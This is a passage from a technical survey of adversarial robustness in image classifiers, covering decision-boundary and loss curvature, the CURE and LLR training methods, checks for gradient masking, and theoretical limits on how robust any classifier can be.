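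| 2018 | distance to the boundary | the distance is larger if the network's loss has low curvature |

The 2016 and 2017 claims agree, and both concern ratios. If a boundary bends towards an image, flattening it without moving its nearest point means that random noise and universal perturbations must be larger to cross it, while the minimal perturbation stays the same. If the boundary bends away from the image, flattening it makes random noise more effective. Neither paper predicts how far the boundary is from the image.

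The 2015 claim concerns the distance, but it is about the boundary as a whole, which can be complicated even if it is flat near every image. In a 2 × 2 version of the images with vertical and horizontal lines, with a tint of 0.05, the best linear classifier adds up the pixels, and its boundary is 0.1 from each image. A quadratic classifier can instead multiply two differences: top left minus bottom right, and bottom left minus top right. The product is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one, whatever the tint. The boundary consists of two crossing flat surfaces, and each image is 0.71 from both. This classifier is more flexible and seven times as robust as the linear one, yet its boundary is flat near every image.

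That leaves the claim of 2018, that low curvature increases the distance itself.

### How adversarial training changes the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began by asking how adversarial training, which had withstood attacks better than other defences, changes a network's geometry. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They trained both further on DeepFool's adversarial examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 and 10 through SVHN. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

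After the extra training, the boundaries were flatter and farther from the images in slices through the input space. To measure the change in curvature, the group estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss at each of 100 test images. The loss is the network's error on the true label as a function of the pixel values. An eigenvalue of 0 means that the loss changes at a constant rate in that direction. A few eigenvalues were large before the extra training, and they were much smaller afterwards.

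A loss that changes at a constant rate is easy to attack, because the gradient at the image already points in the best direction. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
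| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The one-step attack was far weaker than the others on the original network but did nearly as well as the 20-step attack on the retrained one. The last two rows also use a different, stronger attack to test training on DeepFool's examples, which the 2015 DeepFool paper did not do.

### Why curvature could shorten the distance

The group's theorem approximates the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let c be the increase in loss that changes the label, g the gradient at the image, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and u the direction (of length 1) that belongs to it. The length of the minimal perturbation r then satisfies

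(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1).

If c and ‖g‖ are both 1 and ν is close to 0, the perturbation must be at least 1 long. If ν is 4, this lower limit falls to 0.5 because the loss rises at an increasing rate along the perturbation. The lower and upper limits coincide when the gradient points exactly along u. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and u averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after. With a cosine of 0.43, ν = 4, and c and ‖g‖ still equal to 1, the minimal length is between 0.50 and 0.61.

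This result also clears up a disagreement with Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who had attributed adversarial vulnerability to the networks' linearity. A steep linear function needs a smaller change in its input to cross a threshold than one with a gentle slope. For a given slope, more upward curvature makes the required change smaller still.

The theorem assumes that the networks being compared have the same slope and the same c, but training changes both, so it can't show whether low curvature causes the robustness gained from adversarial training or merely accompanies it. To find out, the group trained networks directly for low curvature, without teaching them the right label for any adversarial example.

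### The curvature penalty

The method, called CURE, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss ℓ. Ideally the penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, but that requires too much computation. The group instead took one direction z in which the loss tends to curve strongly, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1, and penalised the change in the gradient over a short step h:

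‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradient is the same at both and the penalty is 0. The step h sets the scale at which the loss should look linear. This matters for networks made of linear pieces, because second derivatives at a single point may not reflect the changes in slope where nearby pieces meet.

The group took trained networks and trained them with the penalty for 20 more passes through the data. The penalty needs two gradient computations per update, whereas a strong attack during adversarial training needs about ten. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then under projected gradient descent, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 12/255 for SVHN. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier papers.

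| Network | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 96.3% / 0.9% | 91.1% / 28.4% | 93% / 33% |

Networks trained with the penalty reached 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks. During training, curvature fell as robust accuracy rose, and the final eigenvalues resembled those of an adversarially trained network. The group suggested that the remaining gap might come from effects beyond second order or from poorly chosen settings.

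Clean accuracy fell by 5 to 14 percentage points. This fits the warning by Jetley and colleagues that networks classify images using the directions in which their decision boundaries curve, although adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a similar amount. In 2017 the EPFL group proposed suppressing the directions in which the boundary bends towards many images. CURE instead penalises curvature of either sign, separately at each image, and the 2018 paper does not test it against universal perturbations.

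### Curvature of the loss and curvature of the boundary

The loss is defined at every point of the input space, not only on the boundary. A linear classifier with two classes has a perfectly flat boundary, but its loss is curved. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. If p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class and w is its weight vector, the curvature of the loss in the direction of w is p(1 − p)‖w‖².

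Rescaling the scores changes the curvature of the loss without moving the boundary. For an image at a distance of 2 from the boundary, the curvature is 0.105 if w has length 1. Halving all the scores lowers it to 0.049. Multiplying them by 10 lowers it to 0.0000002, because the classifier is then so confident that the loss is almost zero for some distance around the image.

A network could therefore reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. Doing so through very high confidence is more misleading, because the gradient of the loss shrinks along with the curvature, which leaves gradient-based attacks with almost no gradient to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking.

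Boundary curvature and loss curvature also involve different directions. The first describes bending along the boundary. After adversarial training, the loss has its strongest curvature in nearly the same direction as its gradient, which typically points across the boundary. CURE penalises changes in both the gradient's length and its direction, but only changes in direction correspond to bending in the surfaces of equal loss.

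Researchers often use the same name for a third kind of curvature. They call a trained network a "flat minimum" if its training loss changes little when its weights, rather than the pixel values, change. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) found that, on small datasets, the directions in weight space with the highest curvature were those that shift sections of the decision boundary, and that networks with more complicated boundaries had more such directions. The result concerns how well networks generalise to new images, and does not show that a flat minimum protects against adversarial perturbations.

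### Tests for hidden gradients

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked their WideResNet for gradient masking in two ways. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, left it at 44.5%. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than the gradient-based attack did.

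An outside test confirmed this. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, covers 49 defended networks. For eight of them, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 30 percentage points below the published figure. The two CURE networks fell by less than 3 points, from 41.4% to 38.5% and from 36.3% to 33.7%. A standard adversarially trained network fell by a similar amount, from 47.0% to 44.0%. Against the better CURE network, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack was again weaker than the gradient-based parts, leaving accuracy at 47.7%.

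CURE's robustness is therefore real, though smaller than first reported. In fact, a strongly curved loss seems to hide gradients more often than a nearly linear one. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, demonstrated this at DeepMind, with Alhussein Fawzi among the co-authors. They adversarially trained five CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the number of attack steps used during training. They also measured how far the loss near an image departs from a straight-line prediction:

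γ = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ is any perturbation within the budget. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, and the networks' accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. They had learned a jagged loss that defeats short attacks, and adversarial examples still existed nearby. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and the accuracy about 46%.

### Training for local linearity

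Qin and colleagues turned this measure into a training method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR). At each update, a short search finds the perturbation for which the straight-line prediction is most wrong, and the method penalises that error along with the predicted change in loss. The justification is a simple inequality:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

If both terms on the right are small, no perturbation of the allowed size can change the loss by much. CURE compares gradients at two points, whereas LLR searches the whole neighbourhood for the point where the loss departs most from linearity.

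They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-8 with smooth activation functions for every method. The weak attack takes 20 steps in the style of the fast gradient sign method, and the strong one targets each wrong class in turn. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
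| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training appeared to lead CURE by 8 points under the weak attack, but led by only 3 under the strong one. DeepFool would have been a poor test of robustness here, because the networks' accuracies were about 13 to 16 points higher under it than under the strong attack. A larger LLR network reached 52.81%, and 52.84% when later tested with AutoAttack. It was the only one of the 49 networks whose accuracy under AutoAttack was not lower than its published figure.

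On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, an LLR-trained ResNet-152 kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 images and a less thorough attack, because targeting each of the 1,000 classes would have taken days. With perturbations of up to 16/255, both methods kept only about 6% accuracy, and LLR was much less accurate on clean images.

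These results strengthen the case that a nearly linear loss makes a network robust, but they do not isolate curvature as the cause, because none of the experiments changes the shape of the boundary while holding the slope of the loss fixed. For the standard training losses, Qin and colleagues proved that a small γ also limits the slope, provided the network classifies the image with some confidence and a quadratic approximation of the loss holds. The linear classifier above shows why, since the square of its loss's slope equals the loss's curvature multiplied by (1 − p)/p. Penalising curvature therefore tends to reduce the slope too. If the loss is low at an image and hardly changes within the budget, no perturbation within the budget can change the label, so a penalty that achieves this comes close to training for robustness directly.

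### Measuring the boundary directly

In the University of Tübingen study, Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundary itself. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class.

For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, until it had 50. It kept pixel values within their valid range throughout the search. Some earlier studies had clipped invalid values afterwards, which changes the angles between perturbations. When the Tübingen group repeated one of those procedures on 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors was still exactly perpendicular.

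The 50 perturbations span a subspace around the image. The researchers searched for the boundary along 100 random directions in this subspace to see whether the boundary is also close between the perturbations.

It was close across the whole subspace, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. The table shows how many of the 100 images each ResNet-50 misclassified when the researchers moved them a given L2 distance along the first or the tenth direction, with pixel values between 0 and 1. (The counts follow from the accuracies in the study's appendix.)

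| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |

An image near an ordinary network's boundary can thus cross it in many independent directions. The researchers take this as evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, and against a later proposal that they lie on sharp protrusions of the boundary. Every distance is an upper bound, so a better search could only find a shorter one.

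The evidence is less complete between the 50 directions. The researchers left out random directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, excluding up to 60% of them for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, where most pixels are fully black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

The group measured curvature near 50 of the images, using ResNet-50s with smooth activation functions so that second derivatives exist everywhere. Each boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Near the images, the ordinary network's mean curvature tended to be negative, which confirms the bias that the EPFL group reported in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to the images. The two networks differed less in random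 subspaces than in those built from adversarial perturbations. A smaller test of the WideResNet on 10 images gave similar profiles, and the training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did.

Adversarial training thus flattens the decision boundary as well as the loss, as the EPFL group's slices had suggested. But the study compares networks after training, so its results don't show whether the flatter boundary contributes to the robustness or is just another effect of the same training.

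### Errors in the earlier curvature formulas

In an appendix to the study, Paiton and colleagues examine how others had calculated boundary curvature. They report that the EPFL papers used different formulas and gave no derivation for any of them. One leaves out the division by the length of the gradient, and the 2018 paper uses the Hessian of the loss, which measures something other than boundary curvature.

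Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis gives the most complete version of the curvature formula, the matrix PHP/‖∇F‖. Here F is a score difference, H is its Hessian, and P should remove a vector's component along the boundary's normal. The thesis and *Classification regions of deep neural networks* both print P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, but this is correct only if ∇F has length 1. The general formula is P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ/‖∇F‖².

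The Tübingen group tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, they report that the thesis formula has an average error of about 150. A direct calculation with F = ‖x‖² gives a smaller average error of 0.8. In this calculation, the formula is right in all nine directions along the sphere but adds a false value of 9 in the normal direction. On a less symmetrical boundary, the mistake can distort the other values too.

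Poole and colleagues had used the correct P, and their formula had an average error of 0.1 when tested on the same sphere. Paiton and colleagues conclude that projecting the Hessian this way cannot give the right curvatures, but this seems wrong given their own figures. In every test on spheres, the error is what nine (in general, n − 1) correct values and one extra zero for the normal direction would produce. Among the 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image, one extra zero makes practically no difference.

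The missing division is more serious, because a single false value can be large enough to change the sign of an average. If the EPFL group's code followed the printed formula, its figures for mean curvature are unreliable. The code may have been correct, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier results may be right for the cases studied. Their method parametrises the boundary as the graph of a function and reproduces the spheres almost exactly. It also finds a negative mean curvature near images, so that finding no longer depends on the disputed formula.

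### Robust accuracy today

*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench ranking for L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, and 30 ImageNet networks for perturbations of up to 4/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a selection of the CIFAR-10 entries from March 2026, which includes networks with robust accuracies of 63% to 66% and clean accuracies of 87% to 94%. The best defences therefore still fail on up to 34% of CIFAR-10 images under changes that are hard to see.

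Medium-sized networks are less robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 48% to 50% accuracy under AutoAttack for a defence added to several forms of adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10. This is about 10 points above the better CURE network but slightly below the 2019 LLR network, which had a different architecture.

For ImageNet, the AutoAttack study of 2020 gives a baseline of 27.6% for an adversarially trained network at a budget of 4. Qin and colleagues reported 47% for LLR, but they used a weaker attack, so the two figures don't show how much LLR would gain under the same test.

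The leading defences do not appear to penalise curvature directly. In the AutoAttack study's list of 25 CIFAR-10 networks, LLR came fifth and the CURE networks fifteenth and twentieth. *VanillaBench* treats the current RobustBench entries as adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training lowers curvature, so these networks probably have fairly flat boundaries without a separate penalty.

Curvature methods have found supporting uses instead. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a linearity penalty to low-compute adversarial training to prevent the collapse that Qin and colleagues saw with one or two attack steps. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevented the loss of robustness on new images that occurs when adversarial training continues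 for too long. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper limit on a network's curvature from its individual layers. The limit can serve as a training penalty and also gives a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary, which neither CURE nor LLR provides.

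## Theoretical limits on the robustness of any classifier

The best defences still fail on about a third of CIFAR-10 images. Better training may prevent many of these failures, or it may be impossible for any classifier to do much better. Members of the EPFL group tried to answer this question with proofs about particular families of classifiers in 2015 and about every possible classifier in 2018.

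### Distinguishability and the bound of 2015

In their first paper on the subject, Fawzi and colleagues considered two classes, 1 and −1, and a classifier that outputs the sign of a score f(x). They assumed that images with small scores lie close to the decision boundary:

distance to the boundary ≤ τ|f(x)|^γ.

The constants τ and γ depend on the family of classifiers, and γ is at most 1. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, τ is 1/‖w‖₂, γ is 1, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

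If the classifier makes no mistakes, |f(x)| is f(x) for images of class 1 and −f(x) for images of class −1. The average of |f(x)| is then the gap between the two classes' mean scores, weighted by how common each class is. Mistakes can raise the average above this gap, but by no more than twice the largest score times the error rate. The average distance to the boundary, ρ, therefore satisfies

ρ ≤ 4^(1−γ) τ (p₁E₁[f] − p₋₁E₋₁[f] + 2‖f‖∞R)^γ,

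where p₁ and p₋₁ are the shares of the two classes, E₁ and E₋₁ are averages over each class, ‖f‖∞ is the largest absolute score and R is the error rate.

A linear classifier's mean score for a class is simply its score for the class's mean image. For two equally common classes, the bound becomes

ρ ≤ ½‖mean₁ − mean₋₁‖₂ + 4MR,

where M is the largest norm of any image. The first term measures what the paper calls distinguishability, and it depends only on the images. If it is small, every accurate linear classifier has a boundary close to the images, however someone trains it.

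The paper's line images are an example. In 5 × 5 images with a tint of 0.02, each pixel belongs to the line in one of the five vertical images, so every pixel of the mean vertical image is 1/5 + 0.02 = 0.22. Every pixel of the mean horizontal image is 1/5 − 0.02 = 0.18. The means differ by 0.04 at each of 25 pixels, so the distance between them is 0.04 × √25 = 0.2. The average distance from the images to an error-free linear classifier's decision boundary can be at most half of this, 0.1, and the classifier that sums the pixels reaches that limit. Without the tint, the means coincide and no linear classifier can separate the classes.

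A quadratic classifier has the score xᵀAx, a weighted sum of products of pixel pairs. Its mean score for a class depends on the matrix C of the average products. For an error-free quadratic classifier, the limit is

ρ ≤ 2√(K‖p₁C₁ − p₋₁C₋₁‖∗),

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. K is the largest ratio the theorem allows between the sizes of A's extreme positive and negative eigenvalues, which rules out a strong bias towards one class.

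Pixels in the same column brighten together in vertical images but not in horizontal ones, so the matrices differ even when the means are nearly equal. In 2 × 2 images with a tint of 0.05, the limit is 0.1 for linear classifiers and about 2.2 for quadratic ones with K = 1. The quadratic classifier that multiplies two pixel differences has an actual distance of 0.71. The quadratic limit is about three times that distance, but it correctly allows for a classifier much more robust than any linear one.

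Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are unstable because they are too inflexible for the difficulty of their task. They tested this on the linear, quadratic and cubic support vector machines they had used in their noise measurements. These machines separated 4s from 5s, or airplanes from automobiles, in images scaled to length 1. They also tested support vector machines whose score is a sum of bell-shaped contributions centred on training images. Narrower bells make these machines more flexible.

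| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: average distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Wide bells | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Narrow bells | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image in the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

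The theory fits the digits well but not the photographs. Moving from linear to quadratic classifiers raised the distinguishability term for photographs from 0.06 to 0.87, while the measured distance fell slightly. The linear bound is also weakened by its error term. The linear classifier misclassified 14.5% of the training photographs, which adds 4 × 0.145 = 0.58 to the 0.06. The theorem therefore allows an average distance of up to 0.64, which is more than the distance to the nearest photograph of the other class.

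### Low flexibility as an explanation for deep networks

Low flexibility is an odd explanation for the vulnerability of deep networks, which are among the most flexible classifiers in use. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether flexibility affects robustness in convolutional networks with one, two and three layers, all trained to an error of about 35% on CIFAR-10. The distance to the decision boundary, measured with DeepFool, increased markedly from one layer to two but only slightly from two to three. Widening a one-layer network made hardly any difference. On ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 had the same relative distance, 0.003. Extra depth had thus largely stopped improving robustness in networks much smaller than those that made adversarial examples famous.

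Fawzi and colleagues did not determine the theorem's constants τ and γ for deep networks and left this to future work. They also stressed that a higher limit on robustness for quadratic classifiers does not make every quadratic classifier more robust than every linear one. A more flexible family may contain a robust classifier that training never finds.

Adversarial training raises the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 0% to more than 40% without changing the network's design, so the family of classifiers with that design includes some that are more robust than the one standard training produces.

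*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues at Google, 2018) gives an even clearer case, in which the two classes are the surfaces of concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The boundary of the quadratic network it studies is always an ellipsoid, so the network can separate the spheres perfectly. When trained on a continuous supply of new random points, the network learned a perfect boundary. When trained on a fixed set of one million points, it reached an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, so the boundary crossed one of the spheres along those axes. Even when the network started from a perfect boundary, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 training steps, because ordinary training lowers the average loss and can make the worst case much worse.

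Low flexibility can therefore explain why linear classifiers, and perhaps very shallow networks, fail on images. For deep networks, the training method and the amount of data are more likely explanations.

### A limit for every classifier

A limit that applies to every classifier has to come from the images, because it cannot depend on the classifier's form. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that the images come from a generator g. It turns a code z, a list of independent standard normal random numbers, into an image g(z), as generative networks of that period did. By then Alhussein Fawzi was at DeepMind, Hamza Fawzi at the University of Cambridge and Omar Fawzi at ENS de Lyon.

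An image classifier also divides the codes into classes, since each code produces an image. Suppose that a flat boundary through the origin divides the codes into two equal classes. A code's coordinate perpendicular to this boundary follows a standard normal distribution, however many entries the code has, so about 68% of codes are within 1 of the boundary and 95% are within 2. But a code with 100 entries has a typical length of 10, and one with 10,000 entries has a typical length of 100, so the boundary gets closer relative to the length of the codes as the number of entries grows.

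By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a flat boundary keeps as many codes as possible at least a given distance away. Adding classes brings the boundaries closer to the codes. With ten equally common classes, at least 89% of codes are within a distance of 1 of a code with a different label, and with 1,000 classes at least 98% are.

A badly shaped boundary can make a classifier much less robust. In the paper's example, the two classes alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, in cells of width 1. If codes have 100 entries, at least 99% of them are then within 0.05 of the other class, compared with 4% for a single flat boundary. The paper therefore recommends boundaries that are flat in the space of codes and warns against classes in many disconnected pieces. A boundary that is flat in the space of codes can still be strongly curved in the space of images, because the generator bends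 it.

To turn distances between codes into distances between images, the theorem assumes that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, moving a code by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. If no class has more than half of the images, the share of images within η of a different label is at least

1 − √(π/2) e^(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. Suppose that L = 1 and that the images are scaled to be as long as their codes. A perturbation of 2L is then 20% of an image's typical length if the codes have 100 entries, and 2% if they have 10,000. No classifier can avoid this limit, but the perturbation size grows in proportion to the generator's L, so a larger L makes the limit weaker.

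The perturbed image in this argument must be one that the generator can produce. Ordinary adversarial perturbations don't have this restriction, so the smallest one is never longer. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved that a simple change to the classifier keeps the two lengths within a factor of two of each other. The new classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and then applies the old one. If a perturbation of length r changes the label, the replacement is at most r from the perturbed image and so at most 2r from the original image. This change can remove perturbations that leave the generator's range, but the limit still applies to those within it.

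The theorem also covers pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, and no class is too common, the share of images for which a single perturbation of size η changes both labels is at least the earlier figure minus 2δ. With η = 2L and 2% disagreement, this lower bound is 79%. This offers a reason why adversarial perturbations transfer between accurate classifiers. The theorem proves only that a shared perturbation exists for each such image, not that an attack on one classifier will find it or that both classifiers will give the same wrong label.

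### The gap between the limit and real networks

To compare the limit with the robustness of real networks, the three authors trained generators with 100-entry codes on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table shows the perturbation size, relative to the image's norm, that is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images. The limit comes from the theorem, and the other figures come from attacks.

| Images and network | Limit for any classifier | Attack restricted to generated images | Unrestricted attack |
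|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

On CIFAR-10, the limit is 500 times the measured robustness of the ordinary network and 50 times that of the adversarially trained one. A perturbation at the limit, 10% of the image's norm, would be easy to see. If CIFAR-10 images are about as bright as ImageNet's, it would be a change of about 13 brightness levels per pixel value. A classifier at the limit would be far more robust than any that exists, so the theorem does not explain why current networks fail under changes of less than one level.

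Most of the gap between the theoretical limit and the networks' measured robustness arises in the step from codes to images. When distance is measured between codes, the limit is 0.016 of the typical code length, and the networks' robustness ranges from 0.0025 to 0.0066, only 2.4 to 6.4 times lower. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi suggested that their estimate of the generator's smoothness was too cautious, which would make the limit for images too high. They hoped that better estimates and better classifiers would close the gap.

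### Spheres and cubes

Two other proofs from 2018 replace the generator with a simple geometric shape. Gilmer and colleagues related the error rate on their inner sphere to the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In n dimensions, this distance is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where μ is the error rate. With n = 500 and 1% errors, the nearest error is about 0.10 away at most. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million only raises the distance to 0.23. In one experiment, a network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the theoretical limit.

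This result applies only to classifiers that make errors. A classifier without errors has no adversarial examples here, and the quadratic network sometimes learned an error-free boundary. Gilmer and colleagues also found that the result does not carry over to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away on average. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the error rate alone does not explain why its errors are so close.

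Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the condition. They considered images as points in a cube, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and any class whose region fills at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of the class's images, where 1 means that they are spread evenly over the cube. The probability that a random image of the class is misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another label is at least

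1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a misprint that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects.)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%, although opposite corners of an ImageNet-sized cube are 388 apart. But U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the cube, so its images would look like random noise. If the class instead fills a smaller cube, half as wide in every dimension, then U = 2ⁿ, where n is the input dimension. The formula then gives a positive probability only if ε is above about 0.47√n, which is a typical change of almost half the brightness range in every pixel value. Even this mild restriction on the images makes the theorem almost uninformative about small perturbations.

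Shafahi and colleagues recognised how much depends on U, and they showed that high dimension alone does not make a problem harder. If every MNIST pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the dimension quadruples and all L2 distances double. They proved that the smallest perturbation able to defeat every classifier also doubles, so it stays the same relative to the image. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule, while ordinary ones became more fragile as the images grew. They also compared enlarged MNIST digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, which the researchers attributed to the greater complexity of its images. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the images, the attacker and the norm.

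### Whether real images meet the assumptions

Human vision is an obvious objection to these proofs, because the generator theorem covers every way of labelling the images, including a person's. If natural images came from a smooth generator with very long codes, tiny changes would alter what people see as well. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi accepted this consequence and concluded that if people need large changes before they see something else, no such generator describes natural images. A realistic generator would need short codes or abrupt jumps, for example a separate generator for each class. With codes of 100 entries, the limits on robustness are still high enough to be consistent with human vision.

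Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) made this reply precise in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its images in a tiny part of the input space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. If each class is also far enough from the others, a robust classifier exists.

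Pal and colleagues give the example of a sphere on which the points of one class cluster around a pole, with their distances from it evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the two classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across it. Because the density at the pole is infinite, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples here. Pal and colleagues take human vision as a sign that natural images may be concentrated in this way too, but they give no general method for finding the robust classifier.

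*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. It accepts that most points of a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but points out that natural images could all lie near the centre, where the argument does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues had partly anticipated this. For images that lie on a thin surface in the cube, they suggested first adding a little random noise, which gives the images a positive volume and a finite density. However, the density can still be enormous. Noise of up to 0.25 in either direction around a single image fills the half-width cube for which the theorem guaranteed almost nothing.

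*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tests the assumption on real photographs by enclosing each class in the smallest box aligned with the main directions of variation and calculating the box's volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average side of the box was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96. At the higher resolution, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues would apply only to perturbations with a mean squared change above about 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. Real attacks needed a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

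The trend in these volumes is less certain than their small size. Each seed class had only 300 original photographs, which the researchers expanded to 30,000 images by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering them. This gives about ten images per dimension at the lowest resolution but just over one at the highest. With so few images, a box can look thinner than the class really is.

Even so, attacks became easier at higher resolutions. To fool an adversarially trained EfficientNet on 90% of the seed photographs, the attack needed a typical change of up to 6.6 brightness levels at 64 × 64 pixels and 1.2 at 400 × 400. The theorems can't account for this trend if their assumptions fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly describes the sphere bound as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

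### Newer proofs

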